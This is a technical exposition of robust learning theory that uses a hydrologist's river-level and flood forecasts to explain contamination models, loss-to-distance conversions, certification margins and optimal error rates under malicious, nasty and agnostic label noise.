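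Any finite sample of readings, however large, has a TV distance of 1 from every continuous distribution, because all the sample's probability sits on finitely many points, to which the distribution gives none. Zhu and colleagues describe two remedies: enlarging the set onto which the method projects until it contains such samples, or comparing distributions only on simple events, such as "the level exceeds t". Restricting the comparison to these events loses nothing for normal distributions with equal spread, because the event that best separates two of them has this form. With 10,000 readings, sampling error adds about 0.016 to ε at 99% confidence, which raises the guarantee for the mean level from 2.5 cm to 3.3 cm. With a million readings, the guarantee is 2.6 cm.

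### A floor under the usual error rate

The modulus also limits what any method can achieve with n examples. Let M(0) be the minimax rate for clean data, which is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee from n undistorted examples. Let ω(ε) be the modulus for TV distances up to ε/(1−ε), the distance within which Huber contamination can make two distributions look the same. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the error under contamination is at least

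max{M(0), ω(ε)}.

Contamination can't make the task easier, because the outliers may look exactly like ordinary data. The quantity ω(ε) comes from the two-worlds argument, so it does not shrink as the dataset grows.

The squared error for the mean of a normal distribution has a floor of order ε², but the floor differs for other tasks. Chen and colleagues also study sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a small set of measurements that vary together strongly. Its floor is of order ε²/s², where s is the strength of the common variation. The floor is higher when s is small because quite different patterns then produce almost the same data, and a few outliers can hide the difference. Ignoring constants, the floor at ε = 5% and s = 0.5 is 0.01, compared with 0.0025 for the mean.

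A robust method can still have a larger error than the lowest achievable. One way to estimate a mean in d dimensions is to take the median of each coordinate separately. Chen and colleagues show that the squared error of this method can be of order dε², whereas Tukey's multivariate median, the point that lies deepest in the data when viewed from every direction, achieves ε². In 100 dimensions, that is a hundredfold difference. However, Blanchet and colleagues note that Tukey's median is NP-hard to compute in high dimensions, so no fast algorithm for it is known or expected.

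The modulus can be far too pessimistic for losses that don't behave like a distance. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with the 0–1 loss, adapted here to rainfall. Suppose two rivers are admissible. River 1 floods when more than 10 mm of rain falls, and river 2 when more than 30 mm falls. On 90% of days the rivers behave identically. On the other 10%, either 15 or 25 mm falls, so river 1 floods and river 2 doesn't. River 1 gets 15 mm on 1% of all days and 25 mm on 9%, while river 2 gets 15 mm on 9% and 25 mm on 1%.

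The two distributions are 0.10 apart in TV. The best rule for river 2 misses every flood on river 1 that follows 15 or 25 mm of rain, so it is wrong on 10% of days, and m(0.10) is at least 0.10. But a hydrologist who can't tell which river she has can forecast a flood whenever rain exceeds 20 mm, and she will be wrong on only 1% of days on either river. A compromise between two rules can be close to both even when they are far from each other, which could not happen if the loss obeyed the triangle inequality. Chao and Dobriban report a different failure of the modulus. When small independent shifts affect data from a uniform distribution, the modulus does not give the best lower limit on the error in locating the distribution, and they need another technique.

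### Continuity of the estimator itself

An older notion of robustness concerns the estimates rather than the loss. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) defines it using the Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are within ε of each other in this distance if their examples can be paired so that the two members of each pair are at most ε apart, except in a share ε of the pairs. For levels in metres, ε = 0.05 allows 5% of the readings to be arbitrary and the others to be off by up to 5 cm.

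An estimator is qualitatively robust at P if, for every ρ > 0, there is an ε > 0, the same for all sample sizes, such that any distortion smaller than ε changes the distribution of the estimates by less than ρ. Hampel proved that an estimator is qualitatively robust if it is a continuous function of the data's distribution in the Prokhorov sense. *Qualitative robustness of statistical functionals under strong mixing* (2012) states the theorem as an equivalence, so every robust estimator is also continuous. According to *De-meaning Simulation Studies* (2026), the median is continuous in this sense, but the sample mean and the other sample moments are not.

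The definition requires that a suitable ε exist for each ρ, but it does not specify how large ε must be. Suppose an estimator's error under a distortion of size ε is 1/ln(1/ε). This error goes to zero as ε does, so the estimator can satisfy the definition. But the error is 0.33 at ε = 5% and still 0.11 at ε = 0.01%, and getting it down to 0.01 requires ε to be no larger than e⁻¹⁰⁰. The definition also does not require estimates to be close to the truth, so a hydrologist who ignores her data and always answers 120 cm has a perfectly robust estimator.

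Hampel's notion also excludes the mean, which many people want to estimate. *Domains of weak continuity of statistical functionals* (2015) treats robustness as a local property, which an estimator can have on a restricted set of distributions. For instance, if all readings must lie between 0 and 1,000 cm, the mean is robust, since replacing 5% of them can shift it by at most 50 cm. But this restriction has to hold for the distorted readings as well as the true ones, whereas the modulus restricts only the true distribution.

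Another option is to change the distance. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2020), in *Statistical Robustness of Empirical Risks in Machine Learning*, study how the lowest attainable risk changes when the training distribution does. For unbounded losses, they add to the Prokhorov distance the difference between the two distributions' averages of some fast-growing function. If that function is the square of the level, the 9999s in case A add about 5 million cm² to the distance. The risk is then continuous under squared loss, but only because a record with 9999s no longer counts as close to the truth.

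Guo and colleagues also distinguish two requirements. As the record grows, the fitted model must approach the best model for P̃, and as P̃ approaches P, the best model for P̃ must approach the best model for P. To guarantee a result about the truth from a finite distorted record, the first requirement must hold uniformly for all P̃ near P, which ordinary convergence results do not ensure.

These demands can conflict for support vector machines, which fit a flexible function by minimising the average training loss plus λ times a measure of the function's complexity. Hable and Christmann prove that the method is qualitatively robust for any fixed λ if the loss is convex and Lipschitz continuous and the functions meet mild conditions. If λ shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, the method loses this robustness under very weak conditions. Yet λ shrinks in this way in every proof known to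 Hable and Christmann that the method reaches the lowest possible risk on every clean distribution.

An inequality that Hable and Christmann take from earlier work quantifies the conflict. In the simplest case, where the loss has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the functions are scaled suitably, a TV distortion of ε changes no prediction by more than 2ε/λ. At ε = 5%, the bound is 0.1 for λ = 1 and 10 for λ = 0.01.

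## Is a model with low loss approximately equal to the true system?

A bound on the clean loss limits a model's average error, but the model may still not resemble the river. If the hydrologist only wants usable forecasts, she needs a loss threshold, a guarantee that the clean loss is at most τ. If she wants to learn from the fitted curve how the river responds to rain, she needs approximate equality, a guarantee that the distance between the model and the true system is at most δ. Either guarantee can hold without the other. Converting one into the other depends on the loss and on how much the river varies for reasons unrelated to rain.

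### Squared loss and the river's own scatter

Let f*(x) now be the mean true level after a day with rainfall x, and suppose that the levels scatter around it with variance σ². A model's error, y − f(x), is the sum of the scatter, y − f*(x), and the model's distance from the truth, f*(x) − f(x). In the square of this sum, the cross term averages to zero, because the scatter averages to zero at every rainfall. This leaves

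L_P(f) = σ² + E[(f(x) − f*(x))²].

Suppose the clean loss is 1.2 cm². If the hydrologist knows that σ² is 1 cm², the average squared distance from f* is 0.2 cm², so the model is typically about 0.45 cm from the truth. If she doesn't know σ², she can conclude only that the average squared distance is at most 1.2 cm². The model may match f* exactly on a river whose scatter has a variance of 1.2 cm², or it may be about 1.1 cm off on a river with no scatter. If she knows only that σ² is at least 0.9 cm², the average squared distance is at most 0.3 cm².

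On clean data she can estimate σ² from pairs of unrelated days with the same rainfall, because half the average squared difference between their levels equals σ².

A model that is approximately equal to the true system doesn't necessarily have a low loss either. When σ² = 1, even f* has a clean loss of 1, so no model meets a threshold of 0.8.

Excess loss doesn't depend on the unknown σ², which cancels when we subtract one risk from another. A proof in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) uses the fact that the difference between two models' risks equals the difference between their average squared distances from the true function f*. A model with zero excess loss is therefore as close to f* as any model in the class, though it may still not be very close.

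Going from distance to loss is easier when predictions and levels are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (2026) shows that, with this scaling, changing a prediction by r changes its squared loss by at most 2r. If two models' predictions differ by at most 0.01 on 95% of the examples and by any amount on the rest, their average losses differ by at most 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.069.

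### Forecasts of probabilities

Many models output probabilities rather than a single value. Log loss scores such a forecast as −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability it gave to what actually happened. If p is the true distribution of outcomes, the excess loss of q over p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·ln(p(y)/q(y)).

Pinsker's inequality uses the excess loss, KL(p‖q), to bound the total variation (TV) distance between the true distribution p and the model q: TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2). For example, if the true chance of a flood is 50% and the model gives 60%, the excess loss is 0.0204, so the TV distance is at most 0.101. The actual distance is 0.10.

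As with squared loss, the conversion applies to the excess loss, not the loss itself. If a river has a 50% chance of flooding each day, even a perfect forecast has a log loss of 0.693.

A small TV distance does not limit the log loss. If a model gives probability zero to an event that happens once in a thousand days, the TV distance can be as small as 0.001, but the average log loss is infinite. *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions* (2026) treats two cases. If every forecast probability is at least some minimum, the log losses of two forecasts differ by at most their TV distance divided by that minimum. Otherwise, one can mix every forecast with a small share α of the uniform distribution, which creates such a minimum and raises the best model's loss by at most −ln(1−α). With α = 1%, this bound is about 0.01.

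Pinsker's inequality is specific to log loss. Beretta, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies*, work out the corresponding inequality for a family of losses with a power parameter, where 1 gives log loss and 2 gives squared error on the probabilities. All these losses are strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities minimise the expected loss. Yet the distance that a given excess loss allows varies a great deal:

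- For parameters up to 1, the bound does not depend on the number of possible outcomes.
- Between 1 and 2, it weakens as the number of outcomes grows.
- Above 2, no bound of this form exists for three or more outcomes, although one still exists for two.

Losses with high parameters hardly penalise errors about rare outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, and a model swaps the last two. The TV distance is 0.01. The excess log loss is 0.011, but with a parameter of 3 the excess loss is only 0.000001.

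The 0–1 loss constrains a model's probabilities even less. If the true chance of a flood is 51% and a model gives 99%, both figures lead to the same warning, so the model has zero excess error even though its TV distance from the truth is 0.48. A small TV distance does, however, limit the excess error. If a forecast is within TV distance δ of the truth, choosing its most likely outcome adds at most 2δ to the error rate, by an inequality that Beretta and colleagues use.

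If the rainfall fully determines whether a flood follows, however, the clean 0–1 loss is the share of days on which the model and the true rule disagree. This share is a distance between the two rules, so guaranteeing a loss below some threshold is the same as guaranteeing that the rules are approximately equal.

### Close to the wrong river

These conversions all hold within a single distribution, so when the hydrologist applies them to her observed loss, they measure how close her model is to whatever system would produce P̃.

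Suppose the river's scatter is σ = 1 cm in case B, where every reading is 2 cm too high. The table compares three models.

| Model | Observed loss (cm²) | Clean loss (cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 2 cm too high (chosen by ERM) | 1 | 5 |
| Predicts 1 cm too high | 2 | 2 |
| Predicts the true mean level, f* | 5 | 1 |

The first model's observed loss is the lowest possible. She could correctly estimate that σ² is 1 by comparing days with equal rainfall, because the offset cancels in the differences. She could then conclude that the model's distance from the true response is zero, but its predictions are 2 cm too high.

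The argument works again if the offset has a known bound. Suppose a model has an observed loss of 1.2 cm², and she knows the gauge is off by at most 2 cm. The model is typically 0.45 cm from the recorded response, which is at most 2 cm from the true one, so it is typically at most 2.45 cm from the truth. Its clean loss is at most 1 + 2.45², or about 7 cm².

Under Huber contamination, a low observed loss guarantees a low clean loss, because L_P(f) ≤ L_P̃(f)/(1−ε). If ε = 5% and the observed loss is 1.2 cm², the clean loss is at most about 1.26 cm².

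But a model with such a low observed loss may not exist. In case A, with a true mean level of 120 cm and 9999 in 5% of the readings, f* has an observed squared loss of about 4.9 million cm². No other single prediction gets below about 4.6 million, so a certificate based on squared loss is useless here.

A model with a low observed loss may not be close to f*. The certified 1.26 cm² includes σ², the variance of the river's own scatter. Without a positive lower bound on σ², the hydrologist can't rule out that the model is 1.1 cm off.

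### Certifying a threshold needs a margin

A small distortion changes a continuous loss only slightly, but it can change whether a model passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.10, a model with a clean loss of 0.0999 passes and one with 0.1001 fails, so passing is a discontinuous function of the distribution. To certify that a model passes, the hydrologist must require an observed loss so far below the threshold that no permitted distortion could have produced it from a failing model.

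For losses between 0 and 1, a threshold of τ = 0.10 and ε = 5%, the limits are as follows.

| Distortion | Certain to pass if the observed loss is | Certain to fail if the observed loss is |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers added (Huber contamination) | at most 0.095 | above 0.145 |
| Readings lost | at most 0.053 | above 0.105 |
| Readings replaced (TV contamination) | at most 0.05 | above 0.15 |

In the first row, the limit for a pass is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. The limit for a failure is 0.05 higher, or 0.145, since every outlier could have a loss of 1. Under TV contamination, we subtract 0.05 from 0.10 for a pass and add 0.05 for a failure. An observed loss between the two limits is compatible with both passing and failing.

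The margin also determines which thresholds can be certified. Under TV contamination with ε = 5%, an observed loss of zero guarantees only that the clean loss is at most 0.05, so no model can be certified for τ = 0.04. Under Huber contamination with the same ε, an observed loss of 0.038 is enough to certify a model for that threshold.

A wide margin rejects good models. If a model has a clean loss of 0.07 and is wrong on every outlier, its observed loss under 5% Huber contamination is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.1165. The model can't be certified, even though its clean loss meets the threshold of 0.10.

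Inspectors of physical products face a similar problem. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international organisation for legal measurement, says that the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% when a measured value lies very close to a limit. Its remedy is a "guard band", a strip just inside the limit where the inspector rejects items anyway. The band is commonly twice as wide as the measurement's standard uncertainty. If the errors are normally distributed, an item that barely passes then has at most a 2.3% chance of being defective. A guard band can also protect against false accusations. Police whose radar has an uncertainty of 2% should act only on readings of about 107 km/h or more if they want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a 100 km/h limit.

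The guide assumes that the user has corrected for all recognised significant systematic effects. In the hydrologist's case such effects remain, so she needs a margin for them as well as for sampling error. With 10,000 held-out readings and a sampling error of 0.016, the measured loss must be at most 0.079 under Huber contamination and 0.034 under TV contamination.

### Adding up several steps

Distances obey the triangle inequality. If a model's prediction is within 1 cm of a gauge's reading, and the reading is within 2 cm of the river's true level, then the prediction is within 3 cm of the true level. Some losses don't obey this inequality. With squared error, the two losses in this example are at most 1 and 4 cm², which sum to 5 cm², but the loss between the prediction and the true level can be 9 cm².

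Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, deal with this by allowing a constant factor. Let e(g₁, g₂) be the expected loss of model g₂ on data that g₁ generates. The "α-triangle inequality" holds if

e(g₁, g₂) ≤ α·(e(g₁, g₃) + e(g₃, g₂)).

For 0–1 loss without label noise, α is 1. For squared loss it is 2, because (a + b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b².

Crammer and colleagues use the inequality to bound the clean loss of a model trained on data from several sources, each slightly different from the target. With unlimited data, the bound is α² times the lowest loss in the class plus (α + α²) times the average loss that separates the sources from the target. These factors are 1 and 2 for 0–1 loss, and 4 and 6 for squared loss. If the river had no scatter, the separation in case B would be 4 cm². With a rich enough class, the bound would then be 24 cm², although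 ERM's loss would be only 4 cm². Crammer and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose.

The factor compounds over longer chains. Suppose there are five steps, each with a squared loss of 1 cm². Applying the inequality one step at a time bounds the loss between the two ends of the chain at 46 cm². Taking square roots first gives a tighter bound. Each step is then a distance of 1 cm, so the ends are at most 5 cm apart and the loss between them is at most 25 cm².

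For a general loss there may be no such inequality at all. Zhu and colleagues replace it with two conditions on the admissible distributions. They start from the fact that two distributions at most ε apart in TV share a midpoint, a distribution one can obtain from either of them by deleting a share ε and rescaling. The argument then has two steps:

1. The best model for P₂ must have a loss of at most ρ₁ on every distribution that results from deleting a share ε of P₂. This includes the midpoint.
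2. Any model with a loss of at most ρ₁ on a distribution obtained by deleting a share ε of P₁ must have a loss of at most ρ₂ on P₁ itself. The midpoint is such a distribution, so the best model for P₂ has a loss of at most ρ₂ on P₁.

For estimating a mean, the second condition follows from the triangle inequality, with ρ₂ = 2ρ₁. For other losses, it has to be proved from assumptions about the true distribution, and it can easily fail. Suppose a model is perfect on 96% of days and 300 cm off on the rest, when there are floods. Its mean squared loss is zero without the floods and 0.04 × 300² = 3,600 cm² with them. So a model that passes a threshold on the midpoint can still have a large loss on P₁ unless something limits its errors on the deleted days.

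### Error against which function?

Researchers measure error under agnostic noise against either the true function or the corrupted one, and Blanc remarks that this choice changes which methods are optimal. ERM achieves the lowest possible error against the corrupted function, about ε. Against the true function, the lowest error a method can guarantee is about ε if its forecasts may be random, and 2ε if it always gives the same forecast for the same input.

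An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Let ε be 5%, and suppose that exactly 20 mm of rain falls on 10% of days. The river either always floods after 20 mm or never does, and everything else about it is known. Either way, the adversary labels half of these days as floods by corrupting only 5% of all labels.

| Forecast after 20 mm of rain | Error against the corrupted labels | Error against the true rule |
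|---|---|---|
| Always "flood" | 5% | 0% or 10% |
| Never "flood" | 5% | 10% or 0% |
| A coin toss each day | 5% | 5% in both worlds |

All three forecasts score equally well on the corrupted labels, but only the coin toss guarantees an error of 5% against the true rule.

### Parameters and internal representations

So far, closeness has meant that two models make similar predictions. Someone who wants to interpret a model may also need its parameters to be close to the right ones. Low loss guarantees this only if the risk curves upwards around its minimum. If the curvature is at least μ, a parameter vector θ at distance d from the best one, θ*, has an excess loss of at least μd²/2. For example, if μ = 1 and the excess loss is 0.02, d is at most 0.2.

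Curvature also limits how far a distortion can move the best parameters. *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data* (2020) proves such a bound for a change in the weights of several data sources. The same steps work for TV contamination. If losses lie between 0 and M and both risks have curvature of at least μ, adding the curvature inequalities for P and P̃ gives

μd² ≤ 2Mε,

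where d is now the distance between the best parameters for P and for P̃. With M = 1 and ε = 5%, d is at most 0.32 for μ = 1, but the limit rises to 3.2 for μ = 0.01. Because of the square, ε has to fall by a factor of 100 to reduce the limit by a factor of 10.

If different parameters give the same predictions, the loss has no curvature between them and the argument fails. Suppose the hydrologist predicts the level from two rain gauges standing side by side, with a coefficient for each. If their readings are always equal, the prediction depends only on the sum of the coefficients. The pairs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (30, −27) have the same loss, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. But they would give very different forecasts if a storm hit only one gauge.

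Neural networks have similar ambiguities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of models that includes image classifiers and language models that predict text one piece at a time. Each model turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation, and has another list for each possible label. The better an input's list matches a label's list, the higher the label's probability. Earlier work showed that if two of these models give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs, and their lists are varied enough, their representations are equal up to an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch.

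Nielsen and colleagues prove that this conclusion can fail when the probabilities differ even slightly. They take a model in which each input clearly matches one label, and build a second by rearranging the representations of the labels along with those of their matching inputs. Both models give the same label the highest probability for every input, but they differ in which labels come next. When the researchers scale up the label representations, almost all the probability goes to the top label, so this difference hardly affects the KL divergence. In their simulation the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a similarity score that equals 1 for linearly related representations never rose above 0.001.

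They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. Two of the classifiers had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a similarity score of only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so their output probabilities were not close. The experiment shows that models with nearly the same loss can differ internally. The evidence that this can happen even when their outputs are nearly equal comes from the theorem and the simulation.

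*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) finds a related gap in models that learn to imitate their training data, in a setting where the data vary more strongly along one hidden direction than along the others. To leading order, the hidden direction has no effect on the KL divergence, so a low divergence doesn't show that a model has found it. Whether the model has found it does affect a distance that compares the distributions along the single direction where they differ most.

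A stricter distance between outputs can restore the link to representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), compares the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This distance fully counts differences between unlikely labels, and models that are close by this measure do have similar representations. A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if no probability is too close to zero, and even then the bound is weak. If every probability is at least 0.001, a KL divergence of 0.0001 still allows a squared logit distance of about 19.

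They tested the difference by training "student" models to imitate a "teacher" that recognised 33 kinds of bird in synthetic images. A linear classifier could also read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's representations with 92% accuracy. Students trained to minimise KL divergence identified the birds slightly better than the teacher, with 93% accuracy against 91%, but a linear classifier could read the attributes from their representations with only 6% accuracy, where guessing gives 3%. For students trained on logits, accuracy was 92% for the birds and 72–75% for the attributes. The logit-trained students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of the gap in attribute accuracy may be due to how well each kind of training worked rather than to the distance it minimised.

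## How much error must a classifier accept when some examples are corrupted?

Suppose the hydrologist now needs to forecast only "flood" or "no flood", not the river's level. Suppose also that the day's weather fully determines the outcome and that her model class contains the true rule. Her error, the clean 0–1 loss, is then the share of days on which her forecast disagrees with that rule. With enough clean data she could make this error as small as she liked, but if a share ε of the examples may be corrupt, she cannot reduce it below a certain minimum. Researchers now know the exact minimum for each of the standard corruption models. It depends on which examples the adversary can corrupt and on whether forecasts may be randomized.

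### Rules that always give the same forecast

Under malicious noise, the adversary controls each example with probability ε and may replace it. Let ε be 5%, and suppose the hydrologist knows whether the river floods after every amount of rain except exactly 20 mm, which falls on 5.26% of days. In world 1 the river always floods after 20 mm, and in world 2 it never does. The adversary replaces every example it controls with a 20 mm day that has the wrong label. Genuine 20 mm days then make up 0.95 × 5.26% = 5% of the record, and false ones make up another 5%. In both worlds, half the recorded 20 mm days are labeled "flood", so the hydrologist can't tell the worlds apart. Whether or not she predicts a flood after 20 mm, she is wrong on 5.26% of days in one of the two worlds.

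For a general corruption rate ε, no method can guarantee an error below ε/(1−ε). Kearns and Li proved this for every class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the equivalent limit on the corruption rate, which must be below a/(1+a) to guarantee an error below a. For example, guaranteeing an error below 10% requires a corruption rate below 9.1%. With enough data, ERM reaches an error of ε/(1−ε), as the earlier bound for Huber contamination suggests.

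The adversary needs to be able to change the rainfall as well as the label. If it could change only the labels of the examples it happened to get, it would reach just 5% of the 20 mm days, leaving the other 95% correctly labeled. Diochnos shows that when only labels can be changed, ERM can get arbitrarily close to zero error at any corruption rate below one half.

Under nasty and agnostic noise, the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt, so it can use all its corruptions on 20 mm days. The floor rises to 2ε, as in the previous section's example with 10% of days in doubt and ε = 5%. Bshouty and colleagues prove this for nasty noise with the same construction, in which two rules differ only on a single "heavy" input that accounts for 2ε of all days. The labels on that input look like draws from the average of the two rules. ERM also reaches this floor, consistent with the earlier bound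 for TV contamination.

### Forecasts that may involve chance

Forecasting by coin toss on the 20 mm days halves the guaranteed error in the malicious-noise example, as it did under agnostic noise in the previous section. Blanc considers it unfair to rule out such forecasts, since the adversary's labels also behave like coin tosses. He also points out that a random forecast is equivalent to stating a probability, as weather services do. The coin toss protects the hydrologist against being wrong on every 20 mm day, but she learns nothing new about the river from it.

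Finding the right mixture of forecasts is much harder for an arbitrary class, where the doubtful inputs aren't marked. According to Blanc, Cesa-Bianchi and others showed in 1999 that no method can get the error below half of ε/(1−ε) under malicious noise. They could reach that value only with more examples than there are possible inputs, and with a reasonable number they reached six sevenths of ε/(1−ε). Blanc closes this gap and the corresponding gaps for nasty and agnostic noise.

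| Corruption model | Lowest guaranteed error, fixed forecasts | At ε = 5% | Lowest guaranteed error, random forecasts | At ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | ε/(1−ε) | 5.3% | half of ε/(1−ε) | 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 2ε | 10% | 1.5ε | 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 2ε | 10% | ε | 5% |
| Agnostic noise | 2ε | 10% | ε | 5% |

The value 1.5ε for nasty noise was a surprise, since earlier work had shown only that the answer lay between ε and 2ε. To adapt Blanc's construction to the river, suppose the hydrologist distinguishes 1,000 types of day, and any subset of them might be the ones that bring floods. Type A makes up 5% of days, and so does another type, B, but she doesn't know in advance which type is B. The remaining types split the other 90% evenly, about 0.09% each.

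The adversary replaces almost all the type B days with type A days that carry the wrong label. The remaining type B days, 0.09% of the record, are also mislabelled. Type A now makes up 10% of the record, with contradictory labels. Every other type makes up 0.09%, with consistent labels, and only type B's are wrong. The hydrologist can guess at random on type A, which gives an error of 2.5%, half of type A's true 5% share. She can't tell which of the other 999 types is type B, so the best she can do is trust all their labels. She then gets type B wrong, which adds another 5%, for a total error of 7.5%.

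If she knew how often each type of day really occurs, she would notice that type B had almost vanished from the record. She could then toss a coin for type B too, and her error would be 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. To learn these frequencies, she needs only a trustworthy list of weather without flood reports, though Blanc's method needs somewhat more entries than there are labelled examples.

### How to find the best random forecast

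Blanc's methods all follow the same plan, which is easiest to see for agnostic noise.

1. **Write the goal as a linear loss.** If a rule c were the true one, the adversary would have had to falsify every label that contradicts c. The hydrologist therefore looks for a single forecast whose disagreement with c is no larger than the record's disagreement with c, for every rule c in the class at once. One of these rules is the true one, and the record contradicts it on at most a share ε of days, so the forecast's error is at most ε. Her loss for each c is the first disagreement minus the second. It is linear in the forecast probabilities, which means that averaging two forecasts also averages their losses.
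2. **Apply the minimax lemma.** This theorem of von Neumann's says that a forecast meeting all these conditions exists if, for every weighted mixture of rules, some forecast meets the condition on average over the mixture. The second task is much easier because the forecast may depend on the mixture. A majority vote always works. If 70% of the mixture says "flood" on some day, then forecasting "flood" contradicts a randomly drawn rule with probability 30%. The recorded label contradicts it with probability 30% or 70%, so it never does better than the vote.
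3. **Keep the votes small.** A vote over an enormous mixture could be so complicated that it fits the record and fails on new days. Blanc instead draws a limited number of rules at random and takes their majority. To come within γ of the optimal error, about 1/γ² rules are enough, leaving constants aside. The final forecast is a random mixture of such votes.

The votes are necessary because random mixtures of the original rules can do worse. Suppose there are 20 equally common types of day, and every rule in the class says that exactly one type brings floods. With ε = 5%, the adversary can relabel all flood days as "no flood". A randomly chosen rule then usually predicts floods on the wrong type of day and misses the real ones, for an error of 10%. The hydrologist can't guarantee an error below 9.5%, however she weights the rules. But the majority of three different rules never forecasts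 a flood, because at most one of the three votes for it on any given day, so its error is only 5%.

Under malicious noise, the loss instead counts errors only on the genuine examples, but the hydrologist doesn't know which examples are genuine. Blanc requires that, for every rule c, the share of examples where c agrees with the record and the forecast is wrong be at most half the share where c contradicts the record. The true rule contradicts the record on at most a share ε of the examples, so the genuine examples on which the forecast is wrong make up at most ε/2 of the record. Dividing by the genuine share, 1−ε, gives the optimal error.

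If 60% of the mixture predicts a flood, a plain majority vote would always forecast one, but Blanc's condition requires forecasting one with a probability between 67% and 75%. He meets it by usually taking the majority of seven randomly drawn rules and occasionally using a single randomly drawn rule. Here, this gives a probability of 69%.

The same forecast also has error at most 1.5ε under nasty noise. It is again wrong on untouched examples that make up at most ε/2 of the record. At worst, it is also wrong on every example the adversary replaced, which adds ε.

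The number of examples needed grows with d/γ² for malicious and nasty noise, where d is the VC dimension of the class. For agnostic noise, Blanc's bound grows roughly with d/γ⁴. Halving γ then takes about sixteen times as many examples, so reducing the error by the last fraction of a percentage point can require many more examples.

### When a fixed forecast is good enough

Randomized forecasts can beat fixed ones only because some inputs are heavy, meaning that a single input accounts for a large share of the data. Suppose that the doubtful 10% of days are spread over 1,000 distinguishable rainfall values, each with 0.01% of days, instead of all having exactly 20 mm of rain. The hydrologist can then toss a coin once for each value and write down the result. Her rule is now fixed, and in either of the two worlds it is right for about half the values, so its error is typically within 0.2 percentage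 points of 5%. Blanc proves that a randomized rule can generally be turned into a fixed one this way when no input is heavy, so the higher minimum errors for fixed forecasts don't apply in that case.

Such averaging is impossible with a heavy input, because a single coin toss determines the forecast for all 10% of days, and that forecast is wrong in one of the two worlds.

### Why the best method depends on the type of corruption

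Among methods with fixed forecasts, ERM is optimal under all these models, so the hydrologist doesn't have to know which one applies. Random forecasts lose this advantage. Suppose 15% of the recorded days had 20 mm of rain, with "flood" on 10% and "no flood" on 5%, and everything else is certain. Two histories fit this record:

- The river always floods after 20 mm, and the "no flood" labels come from malicious noise at a rate of 5%. To reach the optimal error of 2.6%, she must forecast a flood with a probability of at least 3/4.
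- The river never floods after 20 mm, and the "flood" labels come from agnostic noise at a rate of 10%. To reach the optimal error of 10%, she must forecast a flood with a probability of at most 2/3.

No probability satisfies both, and more data won't reveal which history is true. This is Blanc's argument with smaller corruption rates. Choosing the wrong method adds little error in this case. If she chooses 3/4 and the second history is true, her error is 11.25% instead of 10%. In general, the method for malicious noise guarantees 1.5ε under agnostic noise, still better than ERM's 2ε. A hydrologist who can't tell what kind of corruption she faces could therefore reasonably use that method.

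### What a fast algorithm can achieve

The discussion so far has left out computing time. Most of Blanc's methods are fast if ERM is fast. For malicious noise, they call an ERM routine about 1/γ times, each time to find the rule that most violates the condition. Blanc leaves open whether such a fast method exists for nasty noise with a known input distribution.

But ERM can be slow. Diochnos gives an easy case and a hard one. If a rule depends only on how many warning signs are present, the hydrologist can take the most common label for each number of signs. If a rule instead predicts a flood when all the signs on a list are present, finding the list with the fewest contradictions in a corrupted record is computationally hard.

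When corruption is very rare, learners can use a general alternative to ERM. Kearns and Li showed that an efficient method that learns from m clean examples can be adapted to tolerate malicious noise at a rate of about ln(m)/m. At that rate, a sample of m examples is entirely clean with a probability of about 1/m, so if the learner draws a few times m samples, at least one is probably clean. The learner trains on each sample and keeps the rule that performs best in testing. Ignoring constants, this method tolerates a corruption rate of about 0.7% when m = 1,000.

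### From malicious to nasty noise

Blanc and colleagues prove that an efficient method for malicious noise can be converted into one for nasty noise, where the adversary picks the examples to corrupt, if the original method works for every distribution of inputs. If the original method's error under malicious noise is a, the new method is also efficient and its error under nasty noise is at most about a(1−ε) + ε. When a = ε/(1−ε), this bound is 2ε, the lowest error that fixed forecasts can guarantee. When a is half that, the bound is 1.5ε, the lowest error that random forecasts can guarantee.

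The idea is to treat the nasty adversary's removals and its false additions separately. The original method already handles additions. Removing days from a river's record changes the distribution of weather in it, for instance by leaving fewer storms, but a method that works for every distribution of weather still works. Its error is a on the remaining days, which are a share 1−ε of the total, and at worst it is wrong on every day the adversary removed.

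The complete proof has to deal with methods that may succeed only some of the time, a problem that also affects practice. On clean data, the usual remedy is to train the method on several separate parts of the record and keep the rule that does best on a held-out part. The nasty adversary sees the whole record, including the held-out part, and can coordinate its changes across all the parts. Blanc and colleagues give an example in which the usual remedy fails and replace it with a more careful procedure.

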